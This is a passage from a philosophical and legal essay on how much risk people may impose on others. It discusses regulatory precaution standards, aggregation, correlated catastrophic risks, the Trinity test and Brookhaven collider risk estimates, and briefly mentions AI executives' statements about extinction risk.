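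Programming the cars raises Kamm's problem about the brakes again. Engineers could write software that, in a rare emergency, steers towards one pedestrian to avoid hitting five. Beforehand, this improves everybody's chances. The engineers finish their work long before the emergency and never face a known victim, so each thing they do might seem to pass Frick's decomposition test. But the town that disabled its ambulance brakes could make the same defence. If the town was wrong to arrange in advance what its driver was not allowed to do, the same objection applies to the engineers, even though their cars have no driver. Frick's test would then have to count the swerve as a separate step, even though nobody takes it at the time.

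Endörfer's objection also applies to people the cars injure. A company could tell a woman who lost her leg in a driverless crash that the cars had reduced her risk, so she had already received more than she was owed. The cars may have improved her prospects, and an ex ante contractualist who considered only those prospects would have no reason to make the company pay her. On the ex post view, she can ask for compensation because she is one of the people who bore the burden of making everyone else safer.

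## How much precaution can be demanded

Telling an owner to treat the residents reasonably doesn't help him much in deciding whether to buy the $150 million filter. Fried made this complaint about critics of cost-benefit analysis, and an Ohio company, Allstates Refractory Contractors, made a version of it in court. Federal law lets the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set workplace rules that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate", and Allstates argued that those words give the agency no standard at all. An appeals court disagreed in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, over the dissent of Justice Clarence Thomas.

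Keating defends two alternatives to cost-benefit analysis that have guided American regulators for about fifty years. Both can require more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would, without requiring anyone to remove all risk.

### Three standards and one filter

Cost-justified precaution is what a cost-benefit analyst would recommend, so under this standard the owner leaves the filter out.

Feasible precaution means reducing risk as far as possible without ending the activity or ruining its long-term prospects. The owner has to buy the filter if the plant can pay for it and stay in business. Deciding this requires looking at the plant's accounts, but not putting a price on the ten deaths.

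Under the safe-level standard, the owner has to reduce the risk until it is no longer "significant", whatever that costs, and he has to close if he can't afford the filter.

The feasible and safe-level standards apply only to significant risks, so they would apply to the residents' case only if a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year counts as significant. Regulators would disagree about whether it does.

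### Safe levels for food and air

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 allows pesticide residues on food only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure to the chemical, with an extra safety margin for infants and children. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could not keep permitting residues of the insecticide chlorpyrifos while it studied whether they damaged children's brains, because it had not found them safe. The EPA then withdrew permission for all food crops. In 2023 another appeals court overturned that decision because the agency had not properly considered whether farmers could safely keep using chlorpyrifos on eleven crops. The EPA had considered the benefits to farmers when it selected those eleven, but only to decide how to divide an amount of exposure it thought was safe.

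The Clean Air Act uses two standards for hazardous pollutants. The EPA first requires the largest reduction that is "achievable", taking cost into account, which is a version of feasible precaution. Later it examines the remaining risk. If the emissions still give the most exposed person a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, the EPA must consider whether tighter limits are needed for "an ample margin of safety".

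Keating treats one in a million as the line between significant and insignificant risks. In practice, the EPA uses that figure as a trigger for further inquiry. It normally accepts lifetime risks up to about 1 in 10,000 and considers costs when deciding how far below that level to reduce them. An appeals court allowed this approach in 2008.

Over a seventy-year life, the plant's risk adds up to about 1 in 1,400. That is 700 times the trigger and seven times the highest risk the EPA normally accepts. If the deaths were from cancer, the agency would probably reject the risk before considering the filter's cost.

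### Benzene, cotton dust and what an industry can afford

OSHA once tried to tighten its limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, without first showing that the risk was significant. It cut the permitted level from ten parts per million to one, reasoning that no exposure was known to be safe and that employers should therefore go as low as they feasibly could. The Supreme Court set the rule aside in the benzene case of 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the justices, held that OSHA first had to find a significant risk. He pointed out that driving and breathing city air carry some risk, but few people who do them would call either unsafe. Justice William Rehnquist also voted to set the rule aside, but on the ground that Congress had given OSHA almost no guidance by telling it to do what was "feasible".

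Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a one in a thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be. OSHA has since used one in a thousand over a 45-year working life as a guide. In 1987, after estimating deaths from benzene, it adopted the stricter benzene limit again. The plant's risk over 45 years is about 1 in 2,200, which is less than half of OSHA's guide figure for workers, yet the EPA would probably reject that risk for the plant's neighbours.

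The cotton dust case of 1981 concerned what the law requires once a risk is significant. By OSHA's estimate, 100,000 current and former cotton workers had brown lung disease, about 35,000 of them in its most severe form. Employers wanted the agency to show that its new dust limits were worth the cost. The Supreme Court held that it didn't have to, because Congress had already put workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable. OSHA set its main limit at 200 micrograms of dust per cubic metre, having rejected a limit of 100 because the mills lacked the technology to reach it. It allowed 750 in weaving, though it expected some workers to fall ill at that level.

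An employer cannot defeat such a rule merely by showing that nobody complies yet. Keating describes a court upholding a limit on coke oven emissions that even the most modern ovens met only a third of the time. A rule also isn't infeasible just because it would bankrupt a few lagging firms. OSHA considers whether the industry as a whole can bear the cost, and is generally little concerned if compliance takes less than 1% of revenue and 10% of profits. It rejected one proposed limit for electroplating because compliance would have taken 65% of the industry's profits, though only 2.7% of its revenue.

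Suppose an industry consists of ten plants like the one in the example, with total profits of $20 billion a year and revenue of $200 billion. Ten filters would cost $1.5 billion, or 7.5% of profits and 0.75% of revenue, and OSHA would almost certainly call them feasible. If profits were $2 billion and revenue $20 billion, the filters would cost 75% of profits, and the industry would have a good chance of avoiding them, even though the residents would be in the same danger.

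### Later orders and rulings

Since 1981, presidents have told agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules wherever the law permits. A January 2025 executive order put more weight on costs, telling agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. Such orders can discourage an agency from using a statute, though they cannot repeal it.

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate mercury and other pollutants from power plants. Keating reads the decision as requiring cost-benefit analysis unless Congress says otherwise. This reading seems a little strong, since the Court said it was not requiring the EPA to assign a monetary value to every advantage and disadvantage. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so judges now have more say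 over what words such as "feasible" and "achievable" mean.

None of these changes overruled the benzene or cotton dust decisions. But the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt particular plants from an emission standard that remains in force, for up to two years at a time, if the necessary technology is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. In July 2025, President Trump used this power to exempt a group of chemical manufacturers from limits the EPA had adopted in 2024, although the EPA had concluded when it adopted them that the technology existed.

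### A pair of gloves and a damaged dock

Keating also finds the three standards in tort law. He thinks cost-justified precaution was the right standard for the damaged dock in *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, because docks and ships are replaceable.

Keating's example of the safe-level standard is *Green v. Smith & Nephew* (2001). Green, a hospital technologist, used up to forty pairs of latex gloves in a shift and developed a severe allergy, with asthma and life-threatening reactions. According to her evidence, between 5% and 17% of American health workers had a latex allergy. Wisconsin's highest court asked whether the gloves were more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, and she won. Keating thinks she would probably have lost if the court had weighed the gloves' risk against their usefulness, because the manufacturer could hardly have discovered the problem before large numbers of people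 had worn them for years.

That makes the case an awkward example of a standard of precaution. If nobody could have known about the allergy, the manufacturer had no precaution to take, so the court was deciding who should bear the loss. Wisconsin also changed the rule in 2011, and a person suing over a product's design must now show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

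### Gross disproportion in Britain

British law also compares the cost of a precaution with the risk, but it gives safety more weight. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Judges interpret that phrase according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer has to prove this, whereas under the Hand formula the injured person normally has to prove that the precaution was worth its cost.

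The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, set numerical limits on risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as normally intolerable whatever the benefits, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, people who create risks must reduce them until further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

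The plant's risk of 1 in 100,000 falls in the middle. No statute fixes how much disproportion is "gross". At the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the regulator suggested that costs could be twice the benefits for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. The filter costs only one and a half times its benefit, so a British owner would have to buy it.

| Standard | Most that the owner must spend on the filter each year |
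|---|---|
| Cost-justified | $100 million |
| Gross disproportion | $200 million to $1 billion, depending on the multiple |
| Feasible | as much as the industry can pay and survive |
| Safe level | no limit |

The European Commission argued that the British test gave workers less protection than European law required, but the European Court of Justice dismissed its case in 2007. In 2025, by contrast, a government-commissioned taskforce on nuclear regulation complained that excessive caution in applying the test was making power stations needlessly expensive.

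A contractualist has reason to be dissatisfied with the British test of gross disproportion, because it still adds up everyone's gains and losses, only with each death counted at several times its usual value. If the filter cost $1.5 billion and the plant passed this on to 150 million customers at $10 each, the test would excuse the owner from installing it, even though no customer would lose more than $10.

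### Burdens of comparable gravity

Keating's own rule is that a significant risk of grave harm is justified only if removing it would burden other people about as gravely as bearing it burdens those exposed. He uses this rule to choose between the other standards.

He thinks that in a rich country, restricting pesticides to a safe level means a smaller harvest and somewhat less wealth. Those losses aren't comparable to serious illness, so the safe level is the right standard. In a poor country, the same restrictions might leave people short of food, which would be comparable to serious illness, so a legislature could reasonably tolerate more risk.

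He thinks feasible precaution is the right standard when making an activity safe would mean ending an industry as important as cotton milling or oil refining. One reason is that workers may be worse off losing their jobs than keeping them and running the risk. He concedes that this depends on how easily they could find other work, which OSHA doesn't investigate. His other reason is that society can't do without such industries. If fairness required closing one because it couldn't be made safe, it would require closing all similar ones too.

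The argument about jobs doesn't apply to the chemical plant, because most of the residents don't work there and would lose little if it closed. So the owner has to rely on the importance of his product, which may be enough if it is a medicine or a fuel. If the plant makes scented candles, closing it would not commit anyone to closing oil refineries, and the comparability rule seems to require the safe level instead.

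The rule does help with gridlock, in which a single foreseeable death could be enough to forbid any activity. A resident's objection no longer automatically outweighs the cost of every precaution, because at some point the people paying for her safety would have to give up something as urgent as what she stands to lose. But the costs may be very large before that point.

### Masur and Posner against feasibility

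The legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner think regulators should stop using feasibility analysis. In *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010), they examined one OSHA rule and one EPA rule and concluded that the method leads to both too much regulation and too little, and has no moral justification. Posner called the method "conceptually confused" in a blog post with the same title.

Feasible precaution can require too much by cost-benefit standards, since a rich industry might have to spend billions to prevent one death. Critics also make the more surprising charge that it can require too little. Suppose filters for a whole industry would cost $800 million a year and prevent a hundred deaths, a benefit valued at $1 billion. The industry's profits are only $500 million, so the filters would close it, and feasible precaution therefore doesn't require them. A cost-benefit analyst would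 require them, provided that the closure cost workers and customers less than another $500 million. Keating accepts that feasible precaution can be the less protective standard when an activity was not worth its costs to begin with.

In *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*, Driesen (2011) replies that Masur and Posner assume what they set out to prove, because they define too much and too little regulation by comparing total costs with total benefits. In Driesen's example, preventing one worker's death from cancer costs an industry $10 million. If the industry sells a million television sets a year, it can raise the price of each by $10, and nobody will suffer much. If the same expense shuts down much of the industry and puts 10,000 people out of work, it may do damage comparable to the illness. Driesen thinks a regulator could rationally require the precaution even then, and claims only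 that not requiring it is also defensible.

When Driesen wrote, $10 million was more than agencies usually allowed for a life. The rule would pass a cost-benefit test today, using the Transportation Department's value of $14.2 million per life, but it would fail if the cost doubled to $20 a set, and the disagreement would return. The argument that the costs are spread too thinly to matter is persuasive for one rule at a time. A hundred such rules would add $2,000 to the price of a television, and a poor family might then fairly say that the costs did matter.

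Masur and Posner also found anomalies in how agencies apply the method, and Driesen agrees that the practice is unsatisfactory. For example, a regulator has to decide how broadly to define an industry. Chemical manufacturers as a whole might easily afford a filter that would bankrupt the makers of one solvent. Driesen answers that cost-benefit analysts face the same technical problems, and must also estimate how many people a chemical will kill and assign a monetary value to those deaths.

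Feasible precaution has a more serious weakness, however well agencies apply it. A precaution that would close an industry is infeasible whether it would save one life or five thousand. Keating's comparability rule could distinguish between those cases, so feasible precaution is at best a rough version of it.

### Trade-offs without a single scale

In *Between absolutism and efficiency*, a reply to three other commentators, Keating (2019) argues that one can reject cost-benefit analysis without forbidding trade-offs between safety and other goods. He thinks all three tacitly assume otherwise. Forbidding such trade-offs would be unworkable, since people couldn't drive or even cycle. The feasible and safe-level standards allow some safety to be given up to preserve an important industry or people's freedom to act at all, but not for the sake of many small gains, however large their total.

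Mark Geistfeld agrees with Keating that accidents set one person's liberty against another's security, but he would keep cost-benefit analysis and decide people's rights first. If the owner has a right to pollute, safety is worth what the residents would pay for it, but if they have a right to be safe, it is worth the often larger sum they would accept to give it up. Suppose each resident would pay $100 to avoid the risk but would demand $200 to put up with it. If the residents have a right to be safe, the filter is worth $200 million, and the owner has to buy it.

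This proposal is attractive because it gives the residents' rights some weight and still produces a figure. Keating objects that a person with a right may refuse to sell at any price, so Geistfeld needs an objective measure of fair compensation and hasn't explained where it comes from. He also objects to measuring everything in money, which makes a child's wish to drive a powerboat seem important if the child's parents are rich.

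Mark Grady argues that courts already use cost-benefit analysis to decide what counts as careless. He cites *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940), in which a power line fell on a telephone wire during a storm and the noise traumatised a woman who was on the phone. She argued that the company should have insulated the line or hung a wire basket beneath it. The court found that either measure would have made a fallen line more likely to electrocute somebody in the street. Keating points out that the court was comparing two dangers and could see which was worse without putting a price on either. He is right about that case, but it was an easy one. The same reasoning could not settle the question of the plant's filter, because leaving the filter out makes nobody safer.

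Grady also observes that juries deciding whether someone was careless are practically as free as a legislature, and Keating largely agrees. Since juries give no reasons, a plant owner can't learn much about which filters to buy from a verdict. He needs something like OSHA's more specific tests to plan ahead.

Dan Priel doubts that societies put harm prevention first. He thinks people's responses to risk are inconsistent, and that psychology explains them better than principle does, since people react more strongly to known victims and unfamiliar dangers. Keating accepts that people are bad at judging small chances of disaster, and that societies are torn about how much priority to give safety. But he rejects Priel's question of whether "society" should spend $500,000 on preventing car accidents or heart attacks, because nobody is in charge of all that money and particular people have particular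 responsibilities. The maker of Green's gloves couldn't have answered her claim by giving the money to a cancer charity, even if that would have saved more lives.

Driving remains a problem for Keating. He tells Priel that if one standard covers it, that standard is feasible precaution. Taken literally, the standard would require lowering speed limits until people were about to give up their cars, which no country does. Keating doubts that driving is a single activity with a single standard, and he may be right, but driving is the risky activity most people know best.

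### Whether "significant" hides a cost-benefit judgement

Keating gives several reasons for drawing the line at a one in a million lifetime risk. People could sensibly ignore such a small risk, they already face much larger ones, they are alarmed enough by the existing danger of cancer not to want it to grow, and one in a million is a memorable number. None of these reasons involves the cost of reducing the risk further. He also argues that a risk's significance depends on more than its probability. Fuel tanks are probably more likely to explode on motorcycles than in family cars, but the danger stands out more in a family car because people buy one expecting to be protected.

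Cost matters again in that example, since motorcyclists put up with an exposed tank partly because enclosing it would spoil what they like about motorcycles. Keating also compares gains with losses in his deeper argument for tolerating insignificant risks, which is that removing every risk would end all activity and leave everyone worse off. In the broad sense of "cost", then, the threshold does rest on a judgement about costs and benefits. But Keating compares what safety and freedom are worth in each person's life, whereas the analyst weighs a total of small gains against a few people's deaths.

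But this argument shows only that there must be some threshold. It doesn't establish whether a regulator should choose 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000, and the risks in Stevens's two examples differ by a factor of a million. Somebody has to choose a threshold between them by asking how much people would have to give up at each level. The EPA does this fairly openly when it considers costs in deciding how far below 1 in 10,000 to go.

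The threshold can also protect people less than cost-benefit analysis would. Suppose a food additive gives each of 340 million people a lifetime risk of death just under one in a million, which amounts to about five deaths a year. A substitute would cost $1 million a year and, at $10 million per statistical life, save lives valued at about $50 million a year. The safe-level standard still lets the manufacturer keep using the additive. Keating's argument about ending all activity doesn't justify leaving this risk in place, because switching to the substitute wouldn't stop anybody from doing anything. British regulators avoid this result by expecting reasonably practicable precautions even against risks they class as broadly acceptable.

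## When one risk falls on everyone at once

Suppose the chemical plant's emissions are harmless, but it has a storage tank with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of bursting and killing all one million residents at once. A containment wall would remove the danger for $150 million a year. The owner doesn't build the wall and instead pays each resident $150 a year.

| | Emissions | Tank |
|---|---|---|
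| Each resident's annual chance of death | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody dies this year | about 1 in 22,000 | 99,999 in 100,000 |
| Chance that everybody dies this year | practically zero | 1 in 100,000 |

The residents' risks from the emissions are independent, so one resident's death does not make her neighbour's more or less likely. The tank will kill either everyone or no one, so the residents' risks from it are perfectly correlated.

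A cost-benefit analyst multiplies the expected deaths by the value of a statistical life, so the wall is worth $100 million to her, the same as the filter. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call this catastrophe neutrality. They define one risk as more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected deaths but a wider spread of possible death tolls. Someone who prefers the less catastrophic risk is catastrophe-averse, and someone who prefers the more catastrophic one is catastrophe-accepting. Ex ante contractualists are also neutral, because each resident has the same prospects in both cases.

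Ex post contractualists treat the two cases differently because the emissions will almost certainly kill somebody, while the tank probably won't kill anybody. If they weight a harm by the probability that someone will suffer it, a complaint about the tank counts only a hundred-thousandth as much as a complaint about a certain death. So the contractualists who insisted on the filter have little reason to insist on the wall, even though the wall would save as many lives on average.

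### Choosing as if one knew the outcome

To argue for protecting those who end up worst off, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve use the example of two children, Adam and Bill, who are going blind. A stranger, Teresa, can give both of them one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment, rated 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second gives one child full sight and leaves the other severely impaired, at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the one who loses out.

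Each child can expect 0.825 from the second medicine, so it offers both of them better prospects. But Teresa cares especially about whoever is worse off. If she knew which child would lose out, she would choose the first medicine for that child's sake, whichever child it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now, because she already knows what she would do with full information.

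They also say that this argument has no force when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. An official who knew that the tank would hold would leave out the wall and let everyone have the $150. If she knew that it would burst, she would build the wall. She can't tell which she would do with full information, so she can't use the principle to choose, and it gives her no reason to override the residents' prospects.

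Strictly, the principle doesn't cover the emissions either. It applies only if the official would make the same choice in every possible outcome, and there is a 1 in 22,000 chance that the emissions kill nobody. Extending the principle to near-certainties would require a threshold for how probable an outcome must be, though ignoring a chance this small seems harmless.

### The objection when nobody survives

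Critics of aggregation object to the emissions because the survivors' gains can't make up for the deaths. With the tank, no resident gains from another's death. Either it holds, and everyone lives and has the money, or it bursts and everyone dies. The residents are therefore rather like the woman with the furnace, who risks her own life for her own savings.

The objection has to be about the terms of the gamble instead. If the owner keeps the $150 million, he is risking the residents' lives for a gain that only he can receive. They could still object if he lived beside the tank and would die with them, because he alone would profit from running the risk, even though nobody would profit from the deaths.

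Equal payments don't remove every complaint, since some residents may want more than $150 and perhaps nobody asked them. A pilot who tries a stunt with passengers aboard shares their danger, but they can still object that the decision wasn't his to make.

### Whether dying together is worse

Thomas Schelling gave an example in 1968 that favours facing a risk together. A family of four has to fly, and one of the four available aircraft has a defect, but nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they split up. Schelling thought they should fly together, because then hardly any outcome would leave some of them grieving for the others. By contrast, the US president and vice president travel separately because the country needs at least one of them to survive.

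Cass Sunstein compared a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he would give priority to the first, because losing about two-thirds of Americans would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. This is plausible partly because the survivors would have lost most of their doctors, farmers and officials, though this reason doesn't apply if no one survives.

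Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. Ralph Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that anyone who prefers to spread risks evenly between people must accept a more catastrophic distribution of deaths. Suppose one of two workers has a 20% chance of dying and the other has none. If their employer gives each an independent 10% chance instead, the expected number of deaths stays at 0.2. But the chance that both die rises from zero to 1%, and the chance that neither dies rises from 80% to 81%.

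Keeney assumed independent risks, so we can infer little about the tank from his result. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* extends it to risks that depend on one another. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, criticise an earlier approach for not allowing society to care how many others a person dies with.

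Most surveys have found people to be catastrophe-accepting. Rheinberger and Treich list nineteen results, of which thirteen show this, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. In one survey about the London Underground, 67% of participants thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, while 20% thought the opposite.

People may prefer a shared risk because they dislike singling out a few individuals to die, which is a moral reason. They may also not grasp how much worse a thousand deaths are than a hundred, which looks more like a mistake. Most of the questions concerned fewer than 1,000 people, and the answers change with the wording, so the answers are poor evidence about what people think of extinction.

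### Extinction and the refusal to add

Suppose an experiment has a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, and will otherwise yield a drug that saves 100 patients who would certainly have died. A cost-benefit analyst compares 8,000 expected deaths with 100 lives saved and rejects the experiment. Someone who compares individuals one at a time weighs a patient's certain death against another person's one in a million risk, which that person would pay $10 to avoid. None of the 8 billion has nearly as strong a complaint as any patient. A theory that protects individuals from being outweighed by a large total can therefore permit a risk to everyone's life that cost-benefit analysis would rule out.

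The philosopher Emma Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, makes this argument about whom to help. A philanthropist can pay either for treatment that will save ten dying patients, or for research that will halve a one in a million chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research saves fifty lives in expectation. On the ex ante view, though, it reduces each person's chance of death by only five in ten million, which gives each of them a very weak claim compared with a dying patient's.

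The ex post view doesn't help justify the research. If the 100 million risks were independent, Arthur could tell the ten patients that about fifty other people would die if he treated them. But he can't say that here, because the catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one. He is almost certain that no one will die because he treats the patients.

Limited aggregation lets complaints add up only if they are serious enough. Death is as serious as a complaint can be, but Curran doubts that a tiny chance of death is serious enough, so limited aggregation may not justify the research. She imagines a man who sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road, with nobody else around to help. It would be wrong for him to refuse to cross because of a very small chance that a car will kill him. If he can't weigh that risk against the child's life, she argues, 100 million people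 can't weigh such risks against the lives of the ten.

One reply is that Arthur should first ask how bad the harm would be, and afterwards discount it for being unlikely. Deaths from the catastrophe would then be serious enough to add together. Curran answers with the example of a flight path over an island where one person lives. The route would save many passengers a lot of time, but has a tiny chance of dropping an aircraft on the islander. If we compare his possible death with their convenience before discounting, their convenience never counts, so we could never accept any risk of death for the sake of lesser benefits.

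Adding future people makes little difference. Longtermists hold that improving the very long-term future is among our most important moral concerns, partly because so many people may live in it. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Curran cites, think a reasonable estimate is at least a quadrillion. Curran grants that all of them have claims on us, as living people do. But most of what we do now changes each future person's prospects only slightly, so each claim is weak, and for someone who refuses to add claims together, the number of weak claims does not strengthen the case. She allows exceptions where we can affect the future with high probability, such as by leaving money in trust.

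Her argument concerns duties to help, so it doesn't settle what an experimenter may do to others. A defender of rights can say that the experimenter would be endangering 8 billion people, while refusing would only leave the patients without a drug. A contractualist can also assess a general permission instead of one experiment. If people may run any experiment with a one in a million chance of ending human life, then 10,000 such experiments carry a total chance of about 1%, which gives each person a much stronger complaint. That reply is less useful when only a few laboratories could ever run such experiments.

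Curran finds it plausible that morality at least permits us to work on preventing catastrophes, and that it forbids letting a man die to spare any number of train passengers a delay. She suggests that there may be no theory that consistently gives both results.

### The Trinity test

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that its heat might set off fusion in the air's nitrogen and burn up the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to Arthur Compton, another leading physicist on the project. He then asked Hans Bethe and others to check the calculations. They concluded that such a fire was impossible, according to Science Musings (1992).

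Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the physics in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report dated 1946, the year after the test. They found it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but mentioned a "distant probability" that it might behave in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and recommended further work. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calls their refutation fairly definitive. The report does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

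The famous estimate comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Kent, Compton told her he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* instead gives the number as one in three million, and the historian James Hershberg gives 3 in 10 million in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*.

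When H. C. Dudley repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was impossible and "not a matter of probabilities", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced it, but thinks Compton probably did say it, since Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account.

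If Bethe was right, the test never exposed anyone to this danger. The reported limit is still evidence of what a senior official thought he could accept on everyone's behalf. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing them all comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. An official comparing totals might have thought that worth accepting to shorten a war that had already killed tens of millions. If Compton believed the figure and went ahead, he was like the surgeon who operates without checking which ear the patient agreed to, which is wrong even when no harm could have followed.

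Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test in July 1945, so Nazi rule was no longer the alternative. Buck reported that Compton had approved the test himself, but the decision was probably not his alone, because he ran the project's Chicago laboratory and Oppenheimer's laboratory carried out the test for the US Army. Whoever made the decision belonged to a secret programme, and almost none of the 2.3 billion people knew about it.

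### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999, newspapers reported fears about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State that would smash gold nuclei together. The most discussed danger was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. If negatively charged strangelets could exist and the collider made one, the strangelet might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen.

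They also looked for evidence that didn't depend so heavily on theory. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions and have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Wit Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper limit on the risk, and Arnon Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars. Kent multiplied their limits by the world population of about 6 billion.

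| Evidence | Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are the Busza group's revised figures. In their first version, the limits for the Moon were ten times as high, and the group wrote that the two more cautious calculations left "a comfortable margin of error". One of those limits was a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, or 600,000 expected deaths. Kent's published article gave this limit as 1 in 5,000, but he corrected it in 2015 after Eric Johnson queried it. Johnson describes the correction in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

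All the figures are upper limits, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent argues that anyone who relies on a limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. He thinks the government clearly wouldn't have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. If a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number, a limit of 2 in 100 million isn't reassuring enough.

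Alvaro de Rujula, one of Dar's co-authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent took this as a sign that physicists shouldn't be trusted with risk analysis. But someone who refuses to add up different people's losses has a principled reason to resist Kent's comparison. If a machine is certain to kill 120 people, each of them can object to losing her life. If it has a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone, each person can object to a risk valued at about 20 cents, at $10 million per statistical life. Kent has to add those objections together. He also assumes that society shouldn't be catastrophe-accepting, although most people in those surveys were.

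Kent then compared the collider with British rules on nuclear waste, which wouldn't allow more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to the whole population gives a limit of about one in a quadrillion per year. He also considered future lives. If Earth could support 10 billion people for another billion years, and each lived for a century, destroying it would prevent 100 quadrillion lives. Counting them would make the limit ten million times stricter, though Kent admitted it is hard to say who would be harmed by their absence.

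Some people involved in the decision suggested comparing the collider with asteroids instead. The chance of a large asteroid causing human extinction is perhaps one in a billion a year, so they thought a smaller artificial risk might be acceptable. Kent replies that an industry killing 10,000 people a year couldn't excuse itself by pointing out how many people die naturally. That seems right for a risk people could easily avoid.

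After Kent's criticisms, Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassurances and said they were not trying to decide what limit on the risk was acceptable. They still thought the theoretical arguments were enough, which Kent accepts may be defensible. But he understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version of their paper, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. The collider has since run without a disaster, but that was likely even if the risk was 1 in 10,000.

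### A price for human extinction

Posner, whose reading of the Hand formula shaped the economic view of negligence, discussed such dangers in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). According to Rheinberger and Treich, he estimated the cost of human extinction in the year 2100 at $336 quadrillion by multiplying a population of 12 billion by $28 million per statistical life. He used a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction.

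That sum is meaningful when the risk is small, even though no one could pay it. At a risk of 2 in 100 million, the expected cost is $6.7 billion, the total if 12 billion people each paid 56 cents to remove the danger. An analyst can weigh that against what an experiment is worth. At 1 in 100,000, the expected cost rises to $3.4 trillion, so her conclusion depends almost entirely on which limit on the risk she uses. None of these limits is an estimate of the actual risk.

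Some critics think Posner's price is far too low. It covers the people alive in 2100 but not the generations who might have followed them, and Rheinberger and Treich cite Nick Bostrom for the view that extinction would cost much more. But a higher price also makes an experiment easier to defend. Kent points out that basic physics may have a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves or makes possible a great many future lives. If extinction costs $336 quadrillion, a 2 in 100 million chance that the collider's results will one day prevent it is also worth $6.7 billion, and nobody knows how to estimate that chance either.

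Kent would prefer that people agree on acceptable limits on risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment check whether it meets them. Such an agreement would prevent the people who want to run an experiment from choosing the limit after they have calculated the risk, though it wouldn't amount to everyone's consent.

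## Artificial intelligence and people who were not asked

The heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies are building technology that they have said might cause a global catastrophe, whereas the physicists at Brookhaven thought their collider was safe. The mathematician Olle Häggström collects some of these statements in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). In 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the risk at between 10% and 25%. Both men signed a public letter that year on the risk of human extinction from AI.

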